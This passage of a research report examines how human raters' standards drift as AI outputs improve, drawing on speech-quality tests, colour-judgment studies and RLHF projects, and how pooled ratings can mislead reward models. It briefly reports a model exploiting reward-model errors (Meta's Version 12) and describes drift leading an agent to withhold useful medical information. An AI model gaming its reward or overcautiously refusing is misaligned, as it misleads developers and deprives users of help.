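The largest fall, 1.28 points, overstates the effect of the mix of systems. The new listeners were native English speakers, who may notice faults in English that the Japanese listeners of 2021 missed. The system that fell furthest, an entry to the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, was also the worst-ranked synthetic voice in both of the smallest tests, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its high rank in 2021 was unreliable. Comparing the new tests with each other avoids the difference in native language. The system scored 4.12 in 2021, and its reported falls put it at about 3.2 among 23 systems and 2.8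 among 11. These two later scores came from different groups of native English speakers who heard the same recordings of it. The score was 0.4 points lower after the researchers removed 12 systems that had mostly ranked lower in 2021.

The increase in significant differences, from 2 to 25 of the 55 possible pairs, also has more than one cause. The two smallest tests had 384 ratings per system, up from 304 in 2021, and more ratings make small differences easier to detect. The statistical correction for multiple comparisons may also have been milder in the smaller tests. But the test of 46 systems found 562 significant differences, up from 354 among the same systems in 2021, with fewer ratings per system (256). In the test of 93 systems, the number fell from 2,400 to 1,823, probably because each system had only 128 ratings.

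### The falling scores of Tacotron 2

The same narrowing may be happening unintentionally in published research. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its developers' 2018 tests, close to the score for human speech. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that it scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They warn that the three scores are not comparable, because the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data, configurations and steps on the rating scale. The decline is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the idea that researchers compare new systems with ever better rivals, making each published test narrower than the last.

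Comparing scores from different listening tests can produce false claims of success. VALL-E 2's developers announced that their system, which imitates a voice from a short sample, had reached human parity. King rejects the claim because it relied on scores other researchers had reported from many separate listening tests.

### A change of level and a stretch

Under the equation rating = quality − standard, every score should fall by the same amount if a test full of good voices only raises the listeners' standard. The three old Blizzard voices did fall by roughly equal amounts, but in the zoomed-in tests the changes were uneven. The scores of the best systems hardly moved, and one professional audiobook recording gained 0.15 points, while the lower-ranked systems in each test tended to fall furthest.

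A slightly different rule describes this better. Suppose listeners gave the worst voice in a test a 1 and the best a 5, and placed the rest in proportion:

score = 1 + 4 × (quality − worst) / (best − worst)

Take four invented voices of quality 2, 7, 8 and 10, and vary which of them are in the test:

| Voices in the test | Quality 2 | Quality 7 | Quality 8 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 and 8 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | – |
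| All four | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 7, 8 and 10 | – | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Adding the best voice lowers the two middle voices by 0.8 and 1.0 points and narrows the gap between them from 0.7 to 0.5. The modern systems had a similar effect on those of 2013. Then removing the worst voice lowers the same two again, but widens the gap to 1.3 and leaves the top voice's score unchanged. Real listeners follow this rule only partly, as the surplus of high ratings in the smallest test showed.

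Weak voices can also hide differences between strong ones. According to *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), two older baseline systems in that challenge scored so low that they pushed the best entries' scores closer together, and the top three or four entries went through a separate test.

The rule never changes the order of the voices, but in the real tests the order of the top 11 did change. Its rank correlation with the 2021 order was 0.83 in the widest new test and 0.31 in the narrowest. However, the systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in 2021, and the two pairs that had differed significantly kept their order. Most of the reshuffling could therefore reflect uncertainty in the 2021 ranking, so it is not good evidence that listeners had begun to value different qualities.

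### What a learning algorithm would make of such scores

Nobody trained an agent on these ratings, so their effect on learning has to be inferred. For a learner that gets all its scores from one test, the effect looks mild. The group-based advantage formula described earlier removes both the change of level and the stretch. It gives the voices of quality 7, 8 and 10 advantages of about −1.1, −0.3 and +1.3 with scores from either the second or the third row of the table. An algorithm that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation would still move in the same direction, but the stretch would make its steps 2.7 times as large.

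This stretching of scores may even help. Good voices crowd together at the top of a five-point scale, but listeners who heard only good voices spread their scores out more and seem to have told the voices apart better. This supports the curriculum view, though the benefit came from narrowing the set of voices, not from asking listeners to be stricter.

In *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper (2025) says that researchers cannot combine scores from different listening tests into a larger dataset. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on ratings from the 187-system test to predict ratings from the 46-system test, and its predictions were off by about one point.

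Each new test used fresh listeners, so the shift happened within one sitting and did not depend on raters getting used to better work over weeks or months. As an agent improves, its worst outputs tend to disappear, which leaves raters with a set much like the zoomed-in ones. A developer who hired new raters every week would therefore probably still see familiar outputs lose points. If the standard follows the current set, it should also fall again when the set gets worse, at least for raters who never heard the better set.

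### Fixed comparisons and newer tests

Giving listeners something constant to compare with helps only partly. In the MUSHRA listening test, listeners hear several versions of the same clip and score them from 0 to 100. The versions always include a clean reference and a deliberately poor one, called the anchor. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a 2007 study in which scores still moved with the mix of good and bad samples, although the anchors stayed the same.

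In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed anchor and reference, so no other system could affect its score. They tested four codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission. With a better anchor, the codecs' scores fell and the differences among three of the four grew, as they had when Cooper and Yamagishi removed the weakest voices.

In their experiment, listeners scored a codec called Stablecodec below another called ESC when the poorer anchor was included, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test. With the better anchor, the order reversed. Lechler and Balić suspect that distortions in the poorer anchor were responsible, but an ordinary 1-to-5 test had produced the same order as the poorer anchor, and they leave the result unexplained. It is more worrying for a learner than a change in the level of scores, because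 the anchor may also change the criteria by affecting which faults people mind.

What listeners are told may also affect their ratings. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group rated muffled sounds much lower when the sounds served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled sounds. The paper suggests that these listeners may have been expecting something bad because their training had explicitly mentioned "anchors".

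Bailly, André and colleagues (2025), in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, report that listeners who rate isolated sentences from 1 to 5 can no longer tell the best current systems from human recordings, while direct comparisons of the same sentence still reveal faults. Cooper notes that predictors trained on pairwise comparisons are also less affected by range-equalizing bias and can learn from several datasets at once.

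Better synthetic voices may also be affecting how people hear real ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants judged whether clips were human or fake. They identified real recordings correctly less often than most kinds of fake, which the study interprets as a shift towards scepticism. Because participants gave a yes-or-no answer, such a shift would mean that a clip had to sound more human before they accepted it as real. The fakes in the test may not have caused the shift, since people also hear about deepfakes outside the laboratory. Psychologists have studied similar shifts in more tightly controlled experiments and found that people can widen a category as clear examples of it become rare.

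## Blue dots and research proposals: judgments widen as clear cases grow rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In the simplest, people looked at coloured dots and said whether each one was blue. Prevalence-induced concept change means that when examples of something become less common, people extend the concept to things they previously left out.

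### Seven studies of a moving boundary

In Study 1, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots, shown one at a time for half a second. The colours ran from very purple to very blue in small steps. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200, then fell in stages to 6% from the 351st dot on. Levari and colleagues compared each group's first 200 answers with its last 200. The first group's answers had barely changed, but the second group now called blue some purple dots that it had earlier judged not to be blue.

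They then tried to eliminate the effect. In Study 2 they told participants beforehand that blue dots would become less common. In Study 3 they asked some participants to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of these a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. In Study 4 the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once for some participants. The concept of blue still widened every time. By the paper's regression estimates, the effect was about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus than with neither, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone. Asking raters to be consistent therefore looks like a poor safeguard on its own.

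The last three studies reversed the change in frequency or replaced the dots with other material. In Study 5, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue. In Study 6, 48 people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces grew rare, they began to see threats in milder ones. In Study 7, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated for ethics. The share of clearly unethical proposals, such as one that had participants lick frozen human faeces, fell from a third to about 4%. The students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

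After the change, participants still called bluer dots "blue" more often than purpler ones, so they were still judging by color. In this report's terms, the pass mark moved. Study 5 suggests that it can move in either direction, because it moved the other way when blue dots became more common.

### From dots to an agent's mistakes

None of these studies trained an agent, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a rater checks answers in batches of 100 and marks each one as flawed or acceptable. The first batch has 50 clear errors, 20 borderline answers and 30 clean ones. The rater marks all the clear errors and a quarter of the borderline answers as flawed, 55 in all.

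After some training, a batch has 6 clear errors, 20 borderline answers and 74 clean ones. Because clear errors are rare, the borderline answers now look worse to the rater, who marks 12 of them as flawed, for a total of 18. With an unchanged pass mark, the rater would have marked 5 of them, for a total of 11. The shift makes a borderline answer more than twice as likely to fail, and the agent's recorded error rate still falls, but by less than it should.

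If an acceptable answer earns 1 and a flawed one 0, a borderline answer's average reward has dropped from 0.75 to 0.40, while a clean answer still earns 1. Training therefore pushes the agent harder to replace borderline answers with clean ones. Defenders of a rising standard want this, and it helps if the borderline answers really are slightly worse. If they are harmless, the agent learns to avoid them anyway. A reward model trained on both batches without dates would learn a flaw rate of 42.5% for borderline answers (17 of 40), which doesn't match the rater's view at either time.

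The trainers MacGlashan and colleagues had in mind become stricter on purpose, to keep the learner improving. The rater in this example has no such aim and may honestly report that nothing has changed. Levari and colleagues raise the same worry about institutions that fight social problems, whose staff may not recognise their own success because they judge each new case against the milder cases now around it.

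### Telling raters whether they were right

Many earlier studies had found the opposite of Levari and colleagues' result. People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often and become more reluctant to say they have found it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

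Levari then worked with researchers who had studied that effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people were told if their answers were right. They analysed data from 51 observers, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both parts, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 and then dropped to 10% without warning. Without feedback, observers called more dots blue after the drop, as in the earlier studies. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue, and sometimes rejected even the bluest ones. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, with or without feedback.

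Lyu and colleagues propose that people monitor whatever information they have. Observers who get no feedback still know roughly how often they press each key. When blue dots become rare, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by calling doubtful dots blue.

With feedback, observers can monitor their errors instead. Suppose an observer misjudges one dot in ten, whatever its colour. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, the observer misses five blue dots and makes five false alarms (purple dots called blue). If only 10 are blue, the observer misses one and makes nine false alarms. The observer sees that nearly all the mistakes are now false alarms, and says "blue" less often to avoid them.

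The order of the two parts mattered. Observers who began with feedback stayed reluctant to say "blue" after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who had feedback first did not widen their judgments when it was withdrawn.

Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes another explanation, in which people judge an item by how it ranks among the items they have recently seen. A purplish dot ranks among the bluest once real blues are scarce. The paper cites a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category also became more extreme, so that the ambiguous items kept the same relative position. Listeners did something similar when they spread their scores over whatever voices a test contained. Ranking can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lyu and colleagues' observers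 saw the same mix of dots with and without feedback, yet their judgments shifted in opposite directions.

### How well the effect holds up elsewhere

Three later studies tested both conditions on other tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells, often a sign of leukaemia. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of a labelling app distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had about a hundred people in each condition search for a letter T among Ls.

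| Study | Share of targets | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, dots | 50%, then 10% | Fewer "yes" answers | More "yes" answers |
| Wolfe, skin lesions | 50% or 20% | Fewer "yes" answers | No significant change |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, blood cells | 50%, then 20% | Fewer "yes" answers, with a smaller shift in experts | No significant change in either group |
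| Cox, letters | 80% or 20% | More misses | More false alarms |

The result with feedback is the same every time, but the widening without feedback is less dependable. Wolfe calls it real but more fragile. It may be weaker for medical images because a cell either is or isn't a blast, even if observers find it hard to tell, whereas nobody can say exactly where blue begins. The share of targets also fell only to 20% in the two medical studies, compared with 6% or 10% in the studies of dots. Another source of stability was that experts who started without feedback were already reluctant to say "blast", perhaps because they are used to settings where such cells are uncommon.

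Two experiments used judgments closer to those people make about an agent's answers. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) gave 138 students 240 statements and asked whether each described a mental illness. As the clear cases grew rare, students applied the label more widely, including to statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw". The effect was small (odds ratio 1.66, p = 0.02). The researchers estimated from simulations that a study of that size had only about a 65% chance of detecting it, so they ask for a larger replication.

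In an earlier study, 419 women called more bodies overweight as pictures of thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates published experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found a much smaller shift that was not statistically significant. The group does not consider this strong evidence against the effect, because the design rarely showed participants the in-between bodies on which their judgments were most likely to change.

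An AI judge, meaning a model that scores outputs in a person's place, may not drift the way people do. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short memory to sort items into two categories, one of which became rare partway through. On a similarly unbalanced test set, the network put 39% of the rare category's items in the common one and almost never made the opposite mistake. This is the low-prevalence effect, and it makes sense for a system trained on correct labels, because favouring the common category reduces total errors. The network was far simpler than the language models that serve as AI judges, so the result is weak evidence about which way those would drift.

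### Known answers mixed into the work

When a rater hunts for flaws, feedback can overcorrect the drift and push the pass mark too low, so that the rater passes real errors and rewards the agent for them. Constant feedback is seldom possible, because a developer who already knew the right answers wouldn't need the rater. But developers can mix in some items whose answers they know.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people on the same labelling app that Wolfe used. Participants looked for blast cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, but always 20% of the rest, which were the images to be labelled. Among these, people who gave yes-or-no answers missed more than a third of the blasts when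 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, and missed fewer but raised more false alarms when 50% did.

Combining several people's answers helped only partly. In the 20% condition, labels pooled from nine people still missed 28% of blasts, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. In an earlier experiment, where participants knew that only 10% of cells were blasts, the average person missed 51% of the blasts. Majority votes in that experiment did worse as the number of voters grew, because a majority is wrong more often than a single voter when each voter is wrong more often than right.

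Epping and colleagues got much better labels by asking raters for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then correcting both individual and pooled estimates against the known answers. In the 20% condition, this reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

A reward model also learns from pooled human labels, so it could pick up the same bias as these image classifiers. The calibration tasks that Bista recommends to counter annotator drift therefore need some care. If raters get feedback on them, the share of bad outputs in the calibration set may affect how strictly they judge everything else.

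### Bananas and felonies

Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that when yellow bananas run short, a shopper should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but when violent crime falls, a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault. The shopper needs the best fruit available, so the standard for ripeness should depend on what is in the shop, whereas the definition of a felony should stay the same however many felonies occur.

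Standards for style, like those for ripe bananas, can mostly shift with what is available. A fairly brief notice deserves praise when all the agent's other notices ramble, but is ordinary once most of them are brief. Raters can judge "concise" relative to what the agent now writes with little harm, as long as nobody pools their ratings with older ones as if the standard had not changed. The standard for factual errors, like that for felonies, should stay fixed, because a notice with the wrong date sends people to an empty hall however many other notices that week are wrong.

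Some qualities are partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of degree. For example, a rater can check whether a summary omits a caveat, but has to judge whether the omission makes the summary misleading. A developer may reasonably decide to require more caveats as the agent improves, and can then tell the raters and record the date, but there is no such record when a rater gradually starts to expect more caveats.

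Harm is the most difficult case, because the concept should stay fixed but there is often no answer key to check raters against. A developer can check a date and give raters feedback on it, but Levari and colleagues note that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a proposal is ethical. For example, an agent that answers questions about medicines might at first recommend dangerous doses in some of its answers. The rater marks those as harmful and passes an accurate description of overdose symptoms. Once the dangerous answers are gone, that description may be the most alarming thing in the batch. If the rater begins to mark it as harmful, the agent will learn to withhold information that could help someone recognise an emergency.

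## Language models trained on ratings from several rounds

When a rater starts to mark descriptions of overdose symptoms as harmful, the effect on the language model depends on how the developer combines the new labels with those from earlier weeks. In the best-documented projects, developers put old and new labels into one dataset and train a single reward model on all of it.

### The training cycle at Anthropic and Meta

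In each training round, developers collect judgments of the current model's outputs, refit the reward model and train the language model against it. They repeat the cycle because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those raters have judged. Training moves the language model towards the highest-scoring outputs, where raters have judged few examples. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, encountered this problem while building an assistant at Anthropic, and responded by collecting new comparisons of outputs from each improved model.

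Their raters chatted with the assistant and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. About 44,000 of these comparisons came from the starting model. Another 52,000 came from a version that wrote several answers, most often 16, and used a reward model to pick among them. The last 22,000 came from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week for five weeks. After each update, they mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained new reward models and assistants.

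The final reward model predicted the raters' choices 74% of the time for the first group of comparisons, 70% for the second and 67% for the third. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. To test whether the later data helped, they trained one assistant on the 44,000 early comparisons alone and another on the same number drawn equally from all three groups. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant, so pooling the rounds did more good than harm.

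Bai and colleagues also suggest that expectations may have risen. When they compared several models, the gaps between the models' ratings were narrower than in an earlier experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also mention "changes in crowdworker expectations", since the workers had mostly been talking to better models. The pool of workers had changed too. A uniform rise in strictness could not have narrowed the gaps, because raters were choosing between two answers. Higher expectations would have had to narrow them in some other way, perhaps by making two poor answers seem equally bad.

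Meta's developers followed a similar cycle through five versions of Llama 2 in 2023. They kept the earlier comparisons and some public datasets gathered from other models, and saw no sign that the public data did harm. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same practice outside chat, with agents that people instructed to build towers. The researchers added the second round of feedback to the first and updated the reward model on both.

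### Pooling scores from two standards

All the chat projects above relied mainly on comparisons. Numerical scores are riskier to pool. Suppose that in round one, raters score drafts of quality 3 and 5 against a standard of 2, giving ratings of +1 and +3. By round two the agent has stopped writing the weaker draft, so raters score drafts of quality 5 and 7 against a higher standard.

The developer fits one reward model to all four ratings without recording the round. If the middle draft has as many ratings from one round as from the other, the score that minimizes the squared error is the average of the two. The learned scores then depend on how far the standard rose:

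| Standard in round two | Draft of quality 3 | Draft of quality 5 | Draft of quality 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Correct |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Compressed |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Reversed |

If the standard rises by *d*, the learned scores are 1, 3 − *d*/2 and 5 − *d*, so each step up in quality adds 2 − *d*/2 to the score instead of 2. All three scores are equal when *d* is 4, the difference in quality between the weak draft and the strong one, and if *d* is larger, the weak draft scores highest.

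Compressed scores still push the language model in the right direction, but less strongly. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself, and halving every gap in reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. Flat scores give the model no guidance, and reversed scores train it to go back to the weak draft.

Training on the pooled data penalizes the newest behaviour rather than the oldest, contrary to the usual complaint about rising standards. The weak draft keeps its +1 because nobody rated it after the standard rose, while the strong draft was rated only under the higher standard. A real reward model also generalizes from features of the text, so if the newer drafts happen to be the ones with headings, it may learn to penalize headings.

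The developer could solve the problem in this example by recording which round each rating came from. With a second standard of 8, the middle draft's rating fell from +3 to −3, so the developer could add 6 to every round-two rating and recover scores of 1, 3 and 5. This works only because raters scored the same draft in both rounds and the standard moved equally for every draft. If the rounds had no draft in common, the developer could not tell whether ratings fell because the raters became stricter or because the agent got worse. Discarding round one would put the middle and strong drafts in the right order, but would leave the reward model with no ratings of the weak draft.

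### When the shift cancels

Suppose the raters compare drafts instead of scoring them. In round one they compare the weak draft with the middle one, and in round two the middle draft with the strong one. Both pairs differ in quality by 2, so under the usual formula raters prefer the better draft 88% of the time, whatever their standard. A reward model fitted to both rounds scores the three drafts 0, 2 and 4, or the same numbers plus a constant. The comparisons determine the gap between the rounds only because both rounds include the middle draft. Without a shared draft, the reward model could only estimate that gap from features the drafts have in common.

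As in the earlier examples, the shift also cancels if a rater scores several outputs together and the developer subtracts the average score from each. With a standard of 8, the middle and strong drafts score −3 and −1. Subtracting their average of −2 gives −1 and +1.

The developer has to do this subtraction before pooling the ratings. Many algorithms also subtract a group average during training, but by then the scores come from the reward model. If the reward model has already learned scores of 1, 0 and −1 for the three drafts, their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

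Neither method corrects for a change in the raters' criteria. In the earlier example, raters at first preferred the readable draft to the accurate one, by 7 to 5. After giving accuracy more weight, they preferred the accurate draft, by 6.8 to 5.8. The readable draft wins 88% of comparisons in the first round and 27% in the second. If both rounds contribute equal numbers of comparisons, it wins 57% overall, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 in its favour. Training then pushes the agent weakly towards the readable draft, even though raters now prefer the accurate one.

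Reward models can sometimes learn conflicting criteria if the text shows which of them apply. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other, but large ones trained on a mixture handled both fairly well. The researchers suggest that these models may first classify the type of conversation and then score it. A dangerous request can be identified from its wording, but a request for a notice reads the same before and after raters change their minds about readability.

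### Stricter votes on unchanged models

The best evidence that people's standards for language models have risen comes from a public website, Chatbot Arena, rather than from a training project. Visitors write a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024.

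For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It fell in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, so the evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for 2023.

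A vote of "both are bad" is a yes-or-no judgment that neither answer reached the voter's pass mark. The results therefore look much like what would happen if only that mark had risen. Individual visitors became stricter over time, by 1.90 points a month among those active for at least a month. Visitors who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote.

Visitors may also have begun to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues had no access to the text of requests or answers, but they had labels for language, subject and difficulty. The rise was still 1.30 points a month among easy, single-turn requests in English, and 1.57 points a month after they adjusted for all the recorded features of the conversation. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though requests may have changed in ways the labels didn't record. The researchers also identified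 visitors by network address, so some of their "same voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

In the listening tests, old voices were rated about a point lower when heard alongside better ones. The timing was different on Chatbot Arena, where a strong model in a visitor's previous comparison did not make the next vote harsher. Visitors seem to have formed their expectations over a longer period, and partly elsewhere, since newcomers arrived with higher standards.

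Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. By August 2024, a typical model had an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the beginning and 20.6% at the end. A developer looking only at that share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift. For each of the most frequently judged models, they measured the monthly change on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction based on the middle draft works the same way, except that it uses an unchanged draft instead of unchanged models.

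This study shows that people can become much stricter about whether an answer is acceptable while their choices between answers stay about the same. That drift affects pooled labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" much more than pooled comparisons. The study doesn't show that the drift harmed learning, because nobody trained a model on the votes.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

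The most detailed recent account of repeated training also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. After each new batch of comparisons, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the data so far, then tested it on each batch separately.

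| Reward model's training data | Type of chat | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | Recorded | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to December | Recorded | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Up to September | Live | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Up to December | Live | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

In recorded chats, raters judged replies in existing conversations, and in live chats they talked to the character themselves. The figures are the percentage of raters' choices that the reward model predicted correctly, so 50% is chance. The September model was barely better than chance on later live chats. Something had changed between batches, possibly the conversations, the replies or the raters.

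Adding later raters' comparisons made the reward model slightly better at predicting the September choices. If those raters had often contradicted earlier ones, it should have become worse. Nie and colleagues credit the improvement to keeping their rating guidelines almost constant. The result is good evidence against a large conflict in criteria, provided that the reward model couldn't tell the batches apart by their text, but it isn't evidence for or against a uniform rise in strictness.

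Nie and colleagues did change some of what they asked of raters. The structured questions changed as the product gained features such as image generation, but two stayed throughout: whether the character had wrongly refused a request, and whether its reply was formulaic. When versions 11 and 12 began to use far too many emojis, the researchers adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer. This deliberate change in criteria, which has a known date, may have penalized a habit that earlier training had rewarded, but the researchers don't say whether earlier raters had liked the emojis.

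A model can also get worse without any change in its raters, as Version 12 did. A reward model trained on user conversations scored Version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But in a test with real users, a measure of engagement fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards aimed for a rate of about 60%.

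In another step, Nie and colleagues generated several replies to a message and kept the best one for further training only if its reward reached a preset threshold. Comparisons determine the gaps between rewards but not where zero lies, so refitting the reward model could unintentionally change how many replies pass, even if every rater judged as before. Nie and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

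Developers can also treat some of their data differently from the rest. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's language model of that name, describes a reward model trained in two stages. The first used about 4 million lower-quality examples, which a group of existing reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality examples, and the developers moved examples whose labels disagreed with human judgments back to the first stage. Their stated concern was that reward models memorize their data, not that raters had become stricter. Still, relabelling old examples with the same group of models would give them a common standard, but it would also copy those models' errors.

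### Ordinary forgetting

A language model may lose a skill when training on new material overwrites it. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. It can look like the result of a change in raters' standards, because in both cases the model stops producing behaviour that once earned high ratings.

Llama 2 became worse at writing rhyming lines when its developers trained the third version only on the best answers from the second. Nothing suggests that raters had lost interest in rhymes. The problem largely went away when the developers added top answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Nie and colleagues also saw losses when they trained a Llama model for engaging conversation, even though they had mixed in some of the original Llama data to limit them. Between the starting model and their seventh version, scores fell from 68.0% to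 50.5% on a mathematics test and from 86.0% to 66.6% on a programming test.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured the effect with the labels held fixed. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained some models on helpfulness comparisons and then harmlessness comparisons, and others in the reverse order. The second stage reduced the average margin by which a model favoured the better answer on the first objective by 69% when helpfulness came first and by 24% when harmlessness did. The models still ranked 55.4% and 61.4% of those pairs correctly, respectively, so they had forgotten only part of what they had learned.

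*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forgot much less with reinforcement learning than with training on example answers, mainly because they learned from their own current outputs. But using current outputs also means that raters keep moving on to better work and may never see the old work again.

Having current raters score archived outputs can separate the two explanations. Suppose an old version of a model wrote a good poem and the current one can't. If today's raters still like the old poem, the model has forgotten how to write it. If they now rate it lower, their standard or criteria have changed. Both can be true at once, and they need different remedies, because more practice on poems would restore the skill but would not make old and new ratings consistent.

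### Inconsistency with other causes

Several studies that come up in this debate measure unreliable ratings rather than rising expectations. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings of identical or similar items differed, and found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

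The verdicts flipped because less consistent raters tended to see less harm. This is a difference between raters, so it can't show that anyone became stricter with experience. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss raters under stress. They offer no measurements, but they show how a small bias can grow. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. A choice that would have split evenly then favors the comforting answer 53 to 47, and the reward model learns to score that answer 0.12 higher. If training reaches its ideal result, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference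 model. With a λ of 0.1, a small value chosen here for illustration, the odds more than triple.

The same arithmetic would apply to any persistent change in criteria, including one that came from experience with better outputs.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when preferences change. They divided comparisons into 100 time steps and had one reward model label the earlier steps and another label the later ones. They trained a small Llama 2 model on all the comparisons and tested it against the newer preferences. Standard DPO did worst when the change came late and affected most of the pairs, because most of the training labels were then outdated. It trailed a method designed for drift by as much as 20%.

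That method, NS-DPO, gives each comparison a weight that shrinks with age. In some of the experiments the weight fell by 5% per time step, so a comparison lost half its influence in about 14 steps. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. Another experiment gradually shifted the labels from American opinions on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the text of each request made no meaningful difference, so recording the date isn't enough unless the training method uses it well.

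These experiments simulate changed criteria rather than a uniform increase in strictness, because the new labels reverse many of the old choices. Giving old data less weight assumes that the newest preferences are the right ones. That assumption makes sense if raters have learned to notice mistakes in fluent text, but not if they have grown tired or careless.

### Old outputs rated again

To check directly whether raters' standards have changed, a developer could mix some unmarked first-round outputs into later rounds. No published language-model project appears to have done this during training. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Chen and colleagues came closest, with repeated votes on unchanged models, but the visitors were judging new answers to new requests. Nie and colleagues tested new reward models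 on old batches, but they used the raters' original labels.

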